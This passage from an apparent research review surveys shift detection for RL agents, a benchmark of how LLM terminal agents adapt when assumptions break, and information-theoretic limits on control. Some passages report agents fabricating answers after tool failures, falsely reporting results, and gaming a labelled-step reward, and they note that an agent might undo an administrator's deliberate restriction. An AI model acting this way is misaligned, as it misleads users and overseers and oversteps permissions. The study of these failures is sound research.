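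A short detection delay can also be misleading. CUSUM had the shortest delay for the main-engine fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault. It also had the lowest average AUROC overall, at 0.495. These results do not contradict the proof that CUSUM is optimal, because that proof applies to a sum of true log-ratios for independent readings. The benchmark's version instead summed one statistic's deviations from a fixed average, and a lander's readings change throughout a normal descent.

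The benchmark covers one environment and one policy, so the ranking may not hold for other agents. The gap between good ranking and prompt alarms likely applies more widely, because it results from how the threshold is set.

### Two statistics, and a guarantee

Detection can improve without a larger model. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) simplifies an earlier time-series detector, DEXTER, which calculates 794 statistics for every window of each reading. DEEDEE calculates only two: the mean of the last ten values, and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the nine before it. The researchers report about 600 times less computation. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM.

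The tests used noise that persists from one step to the next, as it does when a sensor slowly goes wrong. DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96 for readings from a pole balanced on a cart, and between 0.77 and 0.87 for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. PEDM's AUROC fell to about 0.5 in several of these tests, but it was higher than DEEDEE's (0.87 against 0.82) for the arm with strong noise of the simpler kind.

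The result reverses for some changes in dynamics. When the researchers severely altered the arm's commands or applied a strong outside force, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE also processes each reading separately and then averages the scores, so it would miss a fault that changes only the relation between two readings. Aljaafari and colleagues add that averaging may dilute the signal in environments with many readings, though they did not test this.

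A detector's AUROC doesn't guarantee that it will detect the next fault. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. The user picks a number δ, and the method is meant to detect a share 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions (moves from one state to the next). Five networks learn to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. The researchers then record the networks' errors on another set of transitions from the training environment, sort them and use the error at position δ in the list as a threshold. In deployment, the detector reports a transition as unfamiliar if all five errors reach the threshold.

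With δ = 0.05, only 5% of the errors on familiar transitions fall below the threshold, so a single network would flag about 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces this, to about 77% if their errors were independent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to a high false alarm rate.

The guarantee also assumes that the networks reconstruct unfamiliar transitions no better than familiar ones, because the threshold is set entirely from familiar data. This is plausible for most faults but not certain, since such networks sometimes reconstruct strange inputs well. Even if the assumption holds, it gives a 95% detection rate only for each network on its own, and requiring all five to agree could bring the combined rate below that. Training data alone can support a guarantee about false alarms, because they happen under familiar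 conditions, but a guarantee about detection also depends on what the change is like.

The method did well as a practical detector in its own tests, which covered 2,000 runs in each of four environments. Its overall AUROC was 0.875 for a simulated four-legged robot, 0.807 for the lander, 0.765 for a pendulum and 0.759 for the pole on a cart. PEDM scored 0.648 on the lander in this study, which changed gravity, wind, turbulence and the agent's actions. A detector's score on one set of faults is evidently a poor guide to its score on another, even in the same environment.

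### Alarms that come in time

An alarm helps only if it leaves time to respond, such as by stopping the agent, asking for help or learning the new conditions. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) measured this for a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. The researchers then doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a ball, placed it near the table's edge or made it slide. They counted any drop to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres, as harmful.

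Each run with a harmful drop was replayed, with the arm frozen at earlier and earlier steps until the drop no longer happened. This showed the last moment at which an alarm could have helped, which on average came between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. The sliding box led to 68 harmful drops, and freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of them.

The three detectors had similarly high AUROCs, averaging 0.89 to 0.90. With thresholds set above 99% of normal scores, they raised the alarm in time in only 52% to 65% of the cases where it could have helped, and they also raised it in 81% to 85% of the cases where no alarm was needed. A detector of this kind measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which often doesn't match how dangerous it is. Many of the unneeded alarms correctly reported a change that did no harm, since the arm still delivered the heavy box in 82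 of 100 runs.

No detector was best for every change. With the heavy box, PEDM gave timely warning in 43% of the relevant cases, compared with 10% for a detector that compared each state with its nearest neighbour in the training data. When the box started near the table's edge, the nearest-neighbour detector gave timely warning in 92% of the relevant cases and PEDM in 75%.

### Changes that leave no trace

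A detector, however good, cannot detect a change before it affects the readings. The arm's readings describe positions and movements but not weight, so a run with a heavy box produces the same readings as a run with a normal one until the gripper touches the box.

A detector's decision can depend only on the observations so far. If a change doesn't affect the probabilities of those observations, it doesn't affect the probability of an alarm either. For example, if the box is never touched, a detector that raises the alarm in 90% of runs with a heavy box will also raise it in 90% of runs with a normal one. In such cases the divergence in Lorden's formula is zero, and the delay has no upper limit.

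The same holds for the main-engine fault on the lander until the main engine fires. When the bonus moves from one landing pad to the other, the first evidence comes even later, when the agent lands and gets no bonus. If nobody calculates a score in deployment, the agent can keep landing on the wrong pad indefinitely without receiving any evidence of the change.

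## From noticing a change to revising the plan

An alarm signals that something has changed, but usually not what changed or what the agent should do next. A frozen policy like the lander's could not use that information anyway. An agent built on a language model can investigate a surprising result and try another approach, because it reads the result of each command before choosing the next. It often writes out its reasoning as it goes, so researchers can see where an attempt to adapt fails.

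### One obstacle, step by step

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in a terminal, a window for typing commands and reading the computer's output. In one example, an agent has to save a file in the directory /workspace. Its plan depends on being able to write to this directory, which the instructions don't guarantee, and the directory has become read-only.

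The agent *meets* the change when it tries to save the file and the terminal prints an error. It *recognises* the change if it treats the error as a sign that one of its assumptions is wrong. To *diagnose* the change, it has to work out that the disk is read-only. A failed save could also mean that the disk is full, the path contains a typo or the agent's account lacks permission, and each has a different remedy. An agent that wrongly blames permissions will try to change them, and that command will fail too. The agent *revises* its plan by restoring write access or, if the task allows, saving the file elsewhere. Singh and colleagues do not count repeating the error message as a diagnosis, and they count trying a different command as a revision only if it gets past the obstacle.

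Some changes to an environment produce no error message. In one task, the agent had to count the log lines containing each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered environment stored the same text in a different encoding, with an extra zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search found nothing. One run of GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, looked at the raw bytes, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. A run of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search, did not find the cause, and reported that the words were absent.

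In other cases the agent sees evidence of the change only if it looks for it. In two runs, GPT-5.5 built a login service in an environment where an altered setting stopped the finished program from starting. In one run, it launched the program, read the error and fixed the problem. In the other, it checked only that the program file existed, and the service failed all ten tests.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

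Singh and colleagues generate such obstacles with a program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). A random change to a computer would often have no effect on the agent's plan or would make the task impossible, so AGNI starts from runs that succeeded. GPT-5.5 attempts each task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. In a separate role, GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on that the instructions did not guarantee. These may concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do or how the system responds to its commands. For each type of assumption, the model proposes changes that would make such assumptions false. It then builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution.

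AGNI keeps an altered task only if the new reference solution works, the old one fails and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. GPT-5.5 also reads those attempts to confirm that the successful ones dealt with the change. A single attempt to cheat the grader is enough for AGNI to reject the task. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same, so the cost of the change is the difference between two success rates:

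adaptation gap = P_original − P_altered

The final test has 345 pairs of tasks, 140 from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 also rated how likely each change was to occur in practice and gave 72% of the changes a 4 or 5 out of 5.

### What the changes cost

Seven models attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. On Endless Terminals, their average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The averages for TB-Lite were 63.6% on the original tasks and 37.6% on the altered ones, and for Terminal-Bench 2 they were 56.2% and 39.8%. The results for Endless Terminals were:

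| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Loss, in points | Altered runs that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
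| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

Success on the original tasks only roughly predicts success on the altered ones. The same three models were weakest on both, but GPT-5.4-mini went from slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks to 13 points behind it on the altered ones.

The size of the fall is weak evidence of how often changes cause trouble in ordinary use, because AGNI selects changes that defeat a plan that used to work, whereas many real changes don't affect the agent's plan at all. The selection also gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, because the test leaves out any altered task that GPT-5.5 failed eight times. The changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which could bias the test against it, but they affected the other models too. Across models and collections, between 91% and 99% of runs on altered tasks used the changed component, and at most 2.7% of successful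 runs avoided it.

Singh and colleagues note that the test covers one change at a time in fairly short tasks, so it does not show how agents cope with several changes or with very long tasks. It also measures only whether agents finish a task, not whether they should have. For example, an administrator may have made a directory read-only on purpose. An agent that restores write access would then be wrong to do so, even though it adapted successfully.

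### Between recognition and revision

To find out where runs failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each run on the altered Endless Terminals tasks and mark which stages the agent reached. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then reached a diagnosis in 78.5% of runs and a working revision in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Most of the difference between the two models therefore arises after recognition, when the agent has to work out what caused the problem.

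Models that adapted poorly also tended to repeat themselves. After repeating a failed approach, Grok-4.20 did so again at the next step 45% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 50% and GPT-5.5 9%. Even among runs that got past the obstacle, those with a diagnosis succeeded more often. Grok-4.20 completed the task in 64% of runs where it revised its plan after a diagnosis and 20% where it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, because some tasks may be easier both to diagnose and to finish.

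The comparison between the two models is also imperfect because GPT-5.5 ran with high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, while Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. Higher effort helped GPT-5.4-mini, which succeeded on 41.5% of the altered tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort, with its loss shrinking from 44.0 to 32.6 points. But Kimi-2.6 did worse at high effort than at medium. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and had the smallest loss of all seven models, so a lack of reasoning cannot fully explain Grok-4.20's result.

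The choice of judge is a further weakness, because GPT-5.5 labelled the stages but also built the tasks and was one of the models tested. Its instructions required evidence from the run for every label, but it had access to the run's result, which may have made it more likely to find a diagnosis in a successful run. The success rates do not depend on its judgement, because fixed scripts check the finished work.

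Two other tests showed the same kind of failure by different methods. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called OpenAgent around a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answers questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 simple tools, for example to look up a telephone number or calculate a distance. The researchers trained one copy by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates recorded solutions, and another by reinforcement learning. They then changed the tools, the tools' replies, the wording of the questions or the whole subject of the task.

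When a necessary tool returned an error saying it was unavailable and no other tool could do the job, the right response was to say that the question could not be answered. The copy trained by imitation did so in only 0.2% of cases, and typically invented an answer as if the tool had worked. The copy trained by reinforcement learning usually acknowledged the error but often still made up an answer. In one run it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then proposed to "assume" a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that the reward was responsible, since every training question had an answer and the agent earned most of its reward for giving the correct one.

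The other test, from Ye's *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent uses three groups of calendar tools to arrange meetings over 90 turns. All the tools accept the same inputs, but only one group works at any time, and the others return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B works. After turn 40, some runs switch to group C, which has never worked before, while group B keeps working in matched control runs.

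Ye tested four models in 16 runs each. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working calendar tool, gathered the other information it needed and took no forbidden action. Over the next 25 turns, GPT-5.5 completed 98% of turns without the switch and 87% with it. The corresponding rates were 94% and 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 100% and 60% for MiMo-V2.5, and 80% and 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in only six runs, completed 99% of turns after the switch.

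One DeepSeek run had called only tools from group A from the start. Just after the switch to group C, a user asked for a meeting on Tuesday morning. The agent tried two calendar tools from group A and noted that they had failed. It then drafted an email proposing 1:30 in the afternoon, which it had taken from a time-zone tool. It did much the same for all 25 turns and never tried another group.

GPT-5.5 avoided this failure mainly by spreading its calls across groups. After the switch to group C, it called all three groups in 51% of turns, so it usually reached a working tool without settling on one. This approach is reasonable if failed calls have little consequence, but it would be a poor one if each call were slow, cost money or had effects the agent could not undo.

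### What it helps to be told

If finding the cause is the main difficulty, an agent should do much better when someone names it. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a description of the exact change to the instructions, without any advice on how to deal with it. They measured the share of the loss that this recovered:

recovery = (P_told − P_altered) / (P_original − P_altered)

On Endless Terminals, the seven models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. A model with the average loss of 30.7 points would regain about 22 points. The other 9 or so reflect the difficulty of completing the altered task even when the agent knows what has changed. The 71.7% measures more than the value of diagnosis, because an agent that knows of the change from the start also avoids building a plan that will fail.

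In the OpenAgent results, the benefit depends on both the message and the agent. Before any change, the copy trained by reinforcement learning answered 91% of questions correctly. The researchers then disabled one of three tools, each with a working substitute. Averaged over the three tools, its accuracy was 89% when the error message named the substitute, 68% when the message reported only that the tool was unavailable, and 62% when the tool returned nothing. The accuracy of the copy trained by imitation fell from 82% to between 55% and 57%, whatever the disabled tool returned. Being told which tool to use barely helped it, much as notification barely helped the fixed policy in NS-Gym.

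Ye also tried a clearer message, which said that a tool was temporarily unavailable but did not name one that worked. The score here was the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, multiplied together across changes, so it was high only if the agent concentrated on the right group every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.06 with the bare failure message and 0.05 with the clearer one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.36 and 0.34. The samples were small, with only four or five runs per model for the clearer message.

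This result seems to conflict with AGNI's, but AGNI's description gives the agent a diagnosis before it starts, whereas Ye's message mostly repeats what the agent could already infer from the failed call. The scores also measure different things. An agent that calls every group on every turn scores badly on Ye's measure even if it arranges every meeting.

Telling the agents what to do worked much better for the stronger models. Ye instructed them to keep using whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch to a different group as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The scores of MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) barely changed. GPT-5.5 was evidently already able to use this strategy but did not do so by default.

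A general warning that things may change is weaker than any of these messages. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, gave such a warning to agents in a grid puzzle. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. It also has to discover the rule that special tiles follow. If the agent has plenty of energy, touching a special tile produces a key half the time. If its energy is low and the tile is next to a hazard, the tile becomes another hazard.

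By the earlier definitions, this hidden rule is unfamiliar but isn't a shift, because it stays the same. The puzzle also includes shifts. Every 25 steps, conditions can change how reliable movement is and how much energy it uses. Every 50 steps the agent jumps to another place, and after 100 steps its own actions become less reliable or use more energy.

Each model played 50 games on each size of grid. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate on the 6-by-6 grid (50%) and the 10-by-10 grid (38%), and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest on the 8-by-8 grid (42%). On the 6-by-6, 8-by-8 and 10-by-10 grids respectively, GPT-5.2 won 48%, 40% and 26% of games, and GPT-5 mini won 34%, 22% and 30%. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150. Early in each game, it spent much of its energy touching unknown tiles, while the other models put more effort into looking around.

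Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings are unstable and depend on how well a model's strategy suits the conditions. AGNI's reversals support this, but the evidence from the puzzle is weaker. With 50 games, the difference between 50% and 48% is one win, and chance alone often moves a score by 7 points. The researchers tested the difficulties one at a time with only five games per setting, so each game moved the result by 20 points. Some of those tests suggested that noise or sudden jumps could help an agent, but establishing this would take many more games. The main test had no version without the changes or without the warning, so we can't tell how much of the failure the changes caused or whether the warning helped.

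Only GPT-5.5 appears in more than one of the four tests, so the tests' scores cannot be combined into a single ranking. The results for Ye's four models suggest that models with greater general ability also adapt better, but the results for AGNI's seven models fit that pattern only loosely.

### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether practice would improve adaptation. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One training set contained 8,000 unaltered tasks. Two others were the same size, but AGNI had altered half the tasks in each. The altered tasks were versions of either the unaltered tasks in the same set ("paired") or other tasks ("unpaired"). A separate run on unaltered tasks used ECHO, which also trains the model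 to predict what the terminal will print.

The table shows success on the 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, none of which appeared in training. The last column is success on altered tasks divided by success on original tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap, in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, unaltered tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
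| ECHO, unaltered tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half altered, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, half altered, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training raised success on both original and altered tasks but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The model kept about a fifth of its success on altered tasks both before and after training, so the gap widened because success on the original tasks rose, not because the model became worse at adapting. Training on altered tasks returned the gap to about its starting size and raised the share of success kept to nearly half. ECHO came close to the same success on altered tasks without training on them, although its gap remained wide.

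These gains may partly reflect familiarity with the kinds of change AGNI makes, since it altered the tasks for both training and testing. On TB-Lite, a harder collection not used in training, success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 4.1% with unpaired training and 5.0% with paired. With paired training, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on the altered Endless Terminals tasks.

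Lv and colleagues found that the effects of such training can be very specific. When they altered 30% of the examples used for imitation, the model's rate of correct refusal when a necessary tool had failed rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Examples of hopeless failures alone produced nearly all of this improvement. Examples of recovery from unexpected feedback helped the model deal with replaced tools, but alone they raised the refusal rate only to 1.7%. Learning to work around obstacles evidently did not teach the model to recognise when it could not work around them.

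Singh and colleagues also tried to train the stages of adaptation directly by requiring the model to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this requirement to a model that had finished paired training raised its success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%, with a gap of 26.4 points.

Rewarding the labelled steps worked less well. In one version, the model earned a small bonus if, after a failure, it took a step labelled as diagnosis or revision and then tried a new fix. Such steps soon followed 88% of failures, up from 32%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17% to 41%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The bonus depended on the labels and the pattern of commands, so the model could earn it without a correct diagnosis.

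## Limits set by sensors and by available actions

Some of the agents in these tests had the evidence they needed but failed to use it. Better reasoning or more training might fix that. But if an agent's sensors provide too little information, or if none of its available actions would help, no policy can succeed, however the agent learned it. Engineers, physicists and biologists have proved several exact limits of the kind that Glukhov argued for informally.

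Nearly all of them use *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is zero if they are independent. For a sensor that always shows how a fair coin landed, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which equals 1 bit. Mutual information is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that sets the shortest possible detection delay. Here the divergence compares how often values of X and Y occur together with how often they would if X and Y were independent.

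### The most reward a sensor allows

Tesla has favoured cameras alone for its self-driving cars, while Waymo uses many kinds of sensor. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, ask whether a car with only cameras has a minimum collision rate, however good its software. Experiments with existing software can't settle this, because the next version might do better.

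Their bound depends on two numbers. R₀ is the best expected reward an agent could earn without looking at its sensor, and I is the mutual information between the observation and the state. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, any policy whose expected reward R is above R₀ must satisfy

R ln( R / R₀ ) + (1 − R) ln( (1 − R) / (1 − R₀) ) ≤ I

The cap is the largest R that meets this condition. Suppose a lander's wires are crossed with probability one half, and the agent earns 1 for firing the engine that rights the craft and 0 for firing the other. Without evidence about the wiring, it can average at most 0.5. If its observations carry 0.1 nats of information about the wiring, the left-hand side reaches 0.1 when R is about 0.72. No policy can therefore average more than about 0.72, whether it is a small table or a network with billions of parameters.

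If the same policy received readings from an unrelated run, those readings would be useless, and the policy could average at most R₀. The real situation differs only in the link between readings and states, and I measures the size of that difference. Turning readings into actions, and actions into reward, cannot make the two situations more distinguishable. The divergence between R and R₀ therefore cannot exceed I.

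An agent may not be able to reach the cap. A sensor that reports the wiring correctly 72% of the time carries 0.1 nats of information, and an agent that acts on it averages exactly 0.72. Another sensor might reveal the wiring with certainty in 14% of cases and give no information otherwise. It also carries 0.1 nats, but an agent using it would average only 0.57.

The cap also depends heavily on the task. If the wires are crossed only 10% of the time, an agent that assumes normal wiring already averages 0.9. With 0.1 nats of information the cap rises to 0.999, which hardly restricts the agent.

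For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound to the last step and work backwards, each time adding the cap for the remaining steps to the reward a blind action could earn at the current step. The calculation has to cover every possible sequence of actions, and the lander's four actions give about a million sequences of ten steps, so the method suits only short tasks.

### Three robot tasks

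The researchers tested the bound on a simpler lava problem than the one Leike and colleagues used. A robot starts in a random safe cell of a five-cell row, with lava at one end and the goal in the middle. Over five steps, it earns 1 point for each step at the goal, 0.1 in other safe cells and nothing in the lava. Moving left once and then right twice takes it to the goal from any starting cell, so even a blind robot can average 3.425 points. With a sensor that gave random readings, the method returned an upper bound of 3.5 on the average score, very close to what a blind robot can achieve. A robot that always knew its position would average 4.1, so a perfect sensor adds only about 0.7 points in this task.

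In another task, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball. The ball may drift either way, so no fixed plan works well. A standard controller with noiseless readings scored higher than the cap on what any controller could score using a sensor with the researchers' reference level of noise, so no software can make the noisier sensor as good as the noiseless one for this task.

In one task, an agent chose one of ten manoeuvres to get past six randomly placed obstacles, using a depth sensor that measured distance along several rays. The reward was the probability of avoiding a collision. With 5 rays, the highest reward any policy could achieve was 0.79, a limit the researchers estimated from random samples with 95% confidence. A small neural network with 50 rays averaged about 0.86, so no policy using the 5-ray sensor could match it. The researchers used the same method to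 show that a network using a sensor with a 1.5-metre range did better than any policy could with a 0.9-metre range.

These results assume that the designer knows how the sensor behaves and how likely each state is. Each cap holds for one fixed set of conditions, but the designer can recalculate it after any shift in the sensor, the dynamics or the reward. If dust on the lens halves the information in each reading, the new cap applies to every policy, including one retrained for dusty lenses. A policy trained on clean readings may fall far below it. When it is uncertain which environment the agent is in, the state can include the environment, as with the crossed wires. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to later work, although the model is usually inaccurate after an unnoticed shift.

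### A limit that allows for good control

Another weakness of the older method is that it calculates how much information the sensor would provide if the agent acted without feedback. If a robot does not follow the ball, the ball may end up almost anywhere, so each reading seems to provide a lot of information. A robot that follows the ball well keeps it nearly overhead, so each reading provides less. The method therefore overestimates the information from the sensor and sets the cap too high, especially where feedback works best.

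Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, correct for this. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the limit is a minimum. For any positive number β, the lowest expected cost J* that a controller can achieve satisfies

J* ≥ min over u of { −(1/β) ln E[ exp( −β × cost(u) ) ] } − I/β

Here u is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and I is the most information the sensor could supply over the whole task. When β is close to zero, the term in braces is approximately the average cost of following u. A larger β gives more weight to the runs in which u happens to work well, but it also reduces the effect of each nat of information on the limit, which is 1/β. Every β gives a valid limit, so the user picks the β that gives the highest one.

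Linking I to the cost improves the bound. To achieve a low cost, a controller must keep the state close to its target, which limits how much information the sensor can provide. The method takes a proposed cost, calculates the most information available to a controller that achieves it, and uses that amount as I in the bound. If the resulting minimum is higher than the proposed cost, no controller can achieve that cost. Exactly one value lies on the boundary between the costs this test rules out and those it does not, and a simple search finds it.

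The new bound also works when costs have no upper limit and actions vary continuously, neither of which the older method allows. Pacelli and Theodorou tested it on a system whose best possible cost is known. The bound was over half of that cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and over 80% at about 10. However, without control this system would typically stray only about 0.3 from its target, so the sensor was nearly useless at both noise levels, and the bound is closest to the best possible cost when sensing hardly matters.

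The other test was a simulated car that follows a figure of eight and senses its position but not its heading. With little sensor noise, the limit was about 10% of the cost of a practical controller, leaving a wide gap between the costs proved impossible and those achieved. A version of the limit based on the information available without feedback was negative, which is uninformative because the cost cannot be negative. The new method assumes normally distributed sensor noise and costs that grow at least as fast as the square of the distance from the target. Its numerical results for nonlinear systems are approximate because one constant in the calculation is estimated from random samples.

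### Enough different responses

Perfect information is no use to an agent without a suitable action. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as a counting rule, the *law of requisite variety*, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance occurs, an agent sees it and responds, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby assumes that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

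number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose a gust can turn a craft to any of eight equally spaced headings, and the pilot can either do nothing or turn the craft halfway round. If the pilot turns it only when the gust leaves it on one of four adjacent headings, the craft always ends up on one of the other four. No rule can leave fewer final headings, because each response leads to a given final heading from only one starting heading. Two responses can therefore lead to it from at most two, so the eight starting headings must lead to at least four final ones. If the pilot could also make a quarter turn left or right, there would be four responses, enough to reduce the final headings to two. The pilot would need eight responses to return to the same heading every time.

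The eight gusts carry 3 bits of variation and the two responses can remove at most 1, so at least 2 bits remain. More responses help only if the agent can tell when to use them. If its sensor shows only which half of the compass the craft points to, and the pilot always reacts to the same reading in the same way, the pilot uses at most two responses, however many are available. In Ashby's terms, an agent's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

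The law applies both to shifts that add disturbances and to shifts that remove responses. If one of the lander's engines is stuck off, the agent has three actions instead of four, even if it diagnoses the fault perfectly. But the law concerns only the number of outcomes, regardless of their value, so two responses are enough if the pilot can accept any of the four remaining headings.

Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, object that variety can also fall without any matching response. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. This is a good objection to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety, but not to his theorem, which excludes such cases by assumption. Ashby also gives a version of the theorem that covers them, in which the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k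 if up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response. A tortoise's shell, for example, turns many different blows into the same harmless result. Similarly, instead of building a cleverer agent, designers can pad a robot arm to make many different collisions equally harmless.

An agent also has more possible responses when it has more time. If only the outcome after ten steps matters, an agent with two actions per step can choose from 1,024 sequences. An agent with few actions can therefore handle a lot of variety if the variety arrives slowly, which fits Glukhov's idea of a maximum rate of change.

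### What a bit of sensing adds

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put sensing and action into a single bound. They measure how well a controller works by how much it reduces the *entropy* of a system, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits:

reduction with sensing ≤ best reduction without sensing + I(X; C)

I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's choice C. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could without sensing.

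A simple example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither action reduces the uncertainty. A perfect sensor supplies 1 bit of information, which lets the controller make sure the switch is off. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time supplies only 0.53 bits, and the controller reduces the uncertainty by the same amount. If the controller could force the switch off whatever its position, it would need no sensor. For the same reason, an emergency stop is useful after an unexpected shift, as long as stopping is safe.

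*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, defines the bound's term for control without sensing as the largest reduction in uncertainty from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. For example, an object is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One action moves it from box 2 to box 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The other moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Without sensing, either action removes only half a bit of uncertainty. One bit of sensing, which shows whether the object is in the first two boxes, lets the controller remove all 2 bits. This is consistent with the bound because an object known to be in one of two boxes is a possible starting distribution, and from there the right action removes 1 bit without further sensing.

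A controller can also waste information. Suppose it measures how far a system is from its target and corrects the error by subtracting the reading. With an almost perfect sensor, it should subtract the full reading. If the sensor's noise then grows as large as the typical error, subtracting the full reading replaces one error with another of the same size. The reading still carries half a bit of information, and subtracting half the reading would use all of that information and halve the variance of the error. A frozen policy trained with the good sensor would gain nothing because it would keep subtracting the full reading instead of adapting to the noise.

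The bound holds for nonlinear systems and covers any shift in the sensor, the starting state or the effects of actions, as long as its terms are recalculated. But success requires more than low entropy, because a craft that always lands in the same wrong place has no uncertainty about its position yet earns no bonus.

### Keeping an unstable system under control

In an unstable system, errors grow unless something corrects them, so the agent needs a steady supply of information. Imagine a craft whose tilt is multiplied by a factor a at every step when nobody corrects it. If the controller knows the tilt to within an interval of width L, one step later the interval has width aL. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval contains the tilt, reducing the width to aL/2ᴿ. The uncertainty stays within limits only if R is at least log₂ a. A system that is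 unstable in several directions needs the sum:

R ≥ Σ log₂ |aᵢ| bits per step, over all factors aᵢ larger than 1 in size

This is the *data-rate theorem*, where the aᵢ are the eigenvalues of the system's dynamics. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts that several researchers proved versions of it for noiseless linear systems controlled over an error-free digital link. In that setting, any rate above the minimum is enough for stability, though not for accurate or efficient control.

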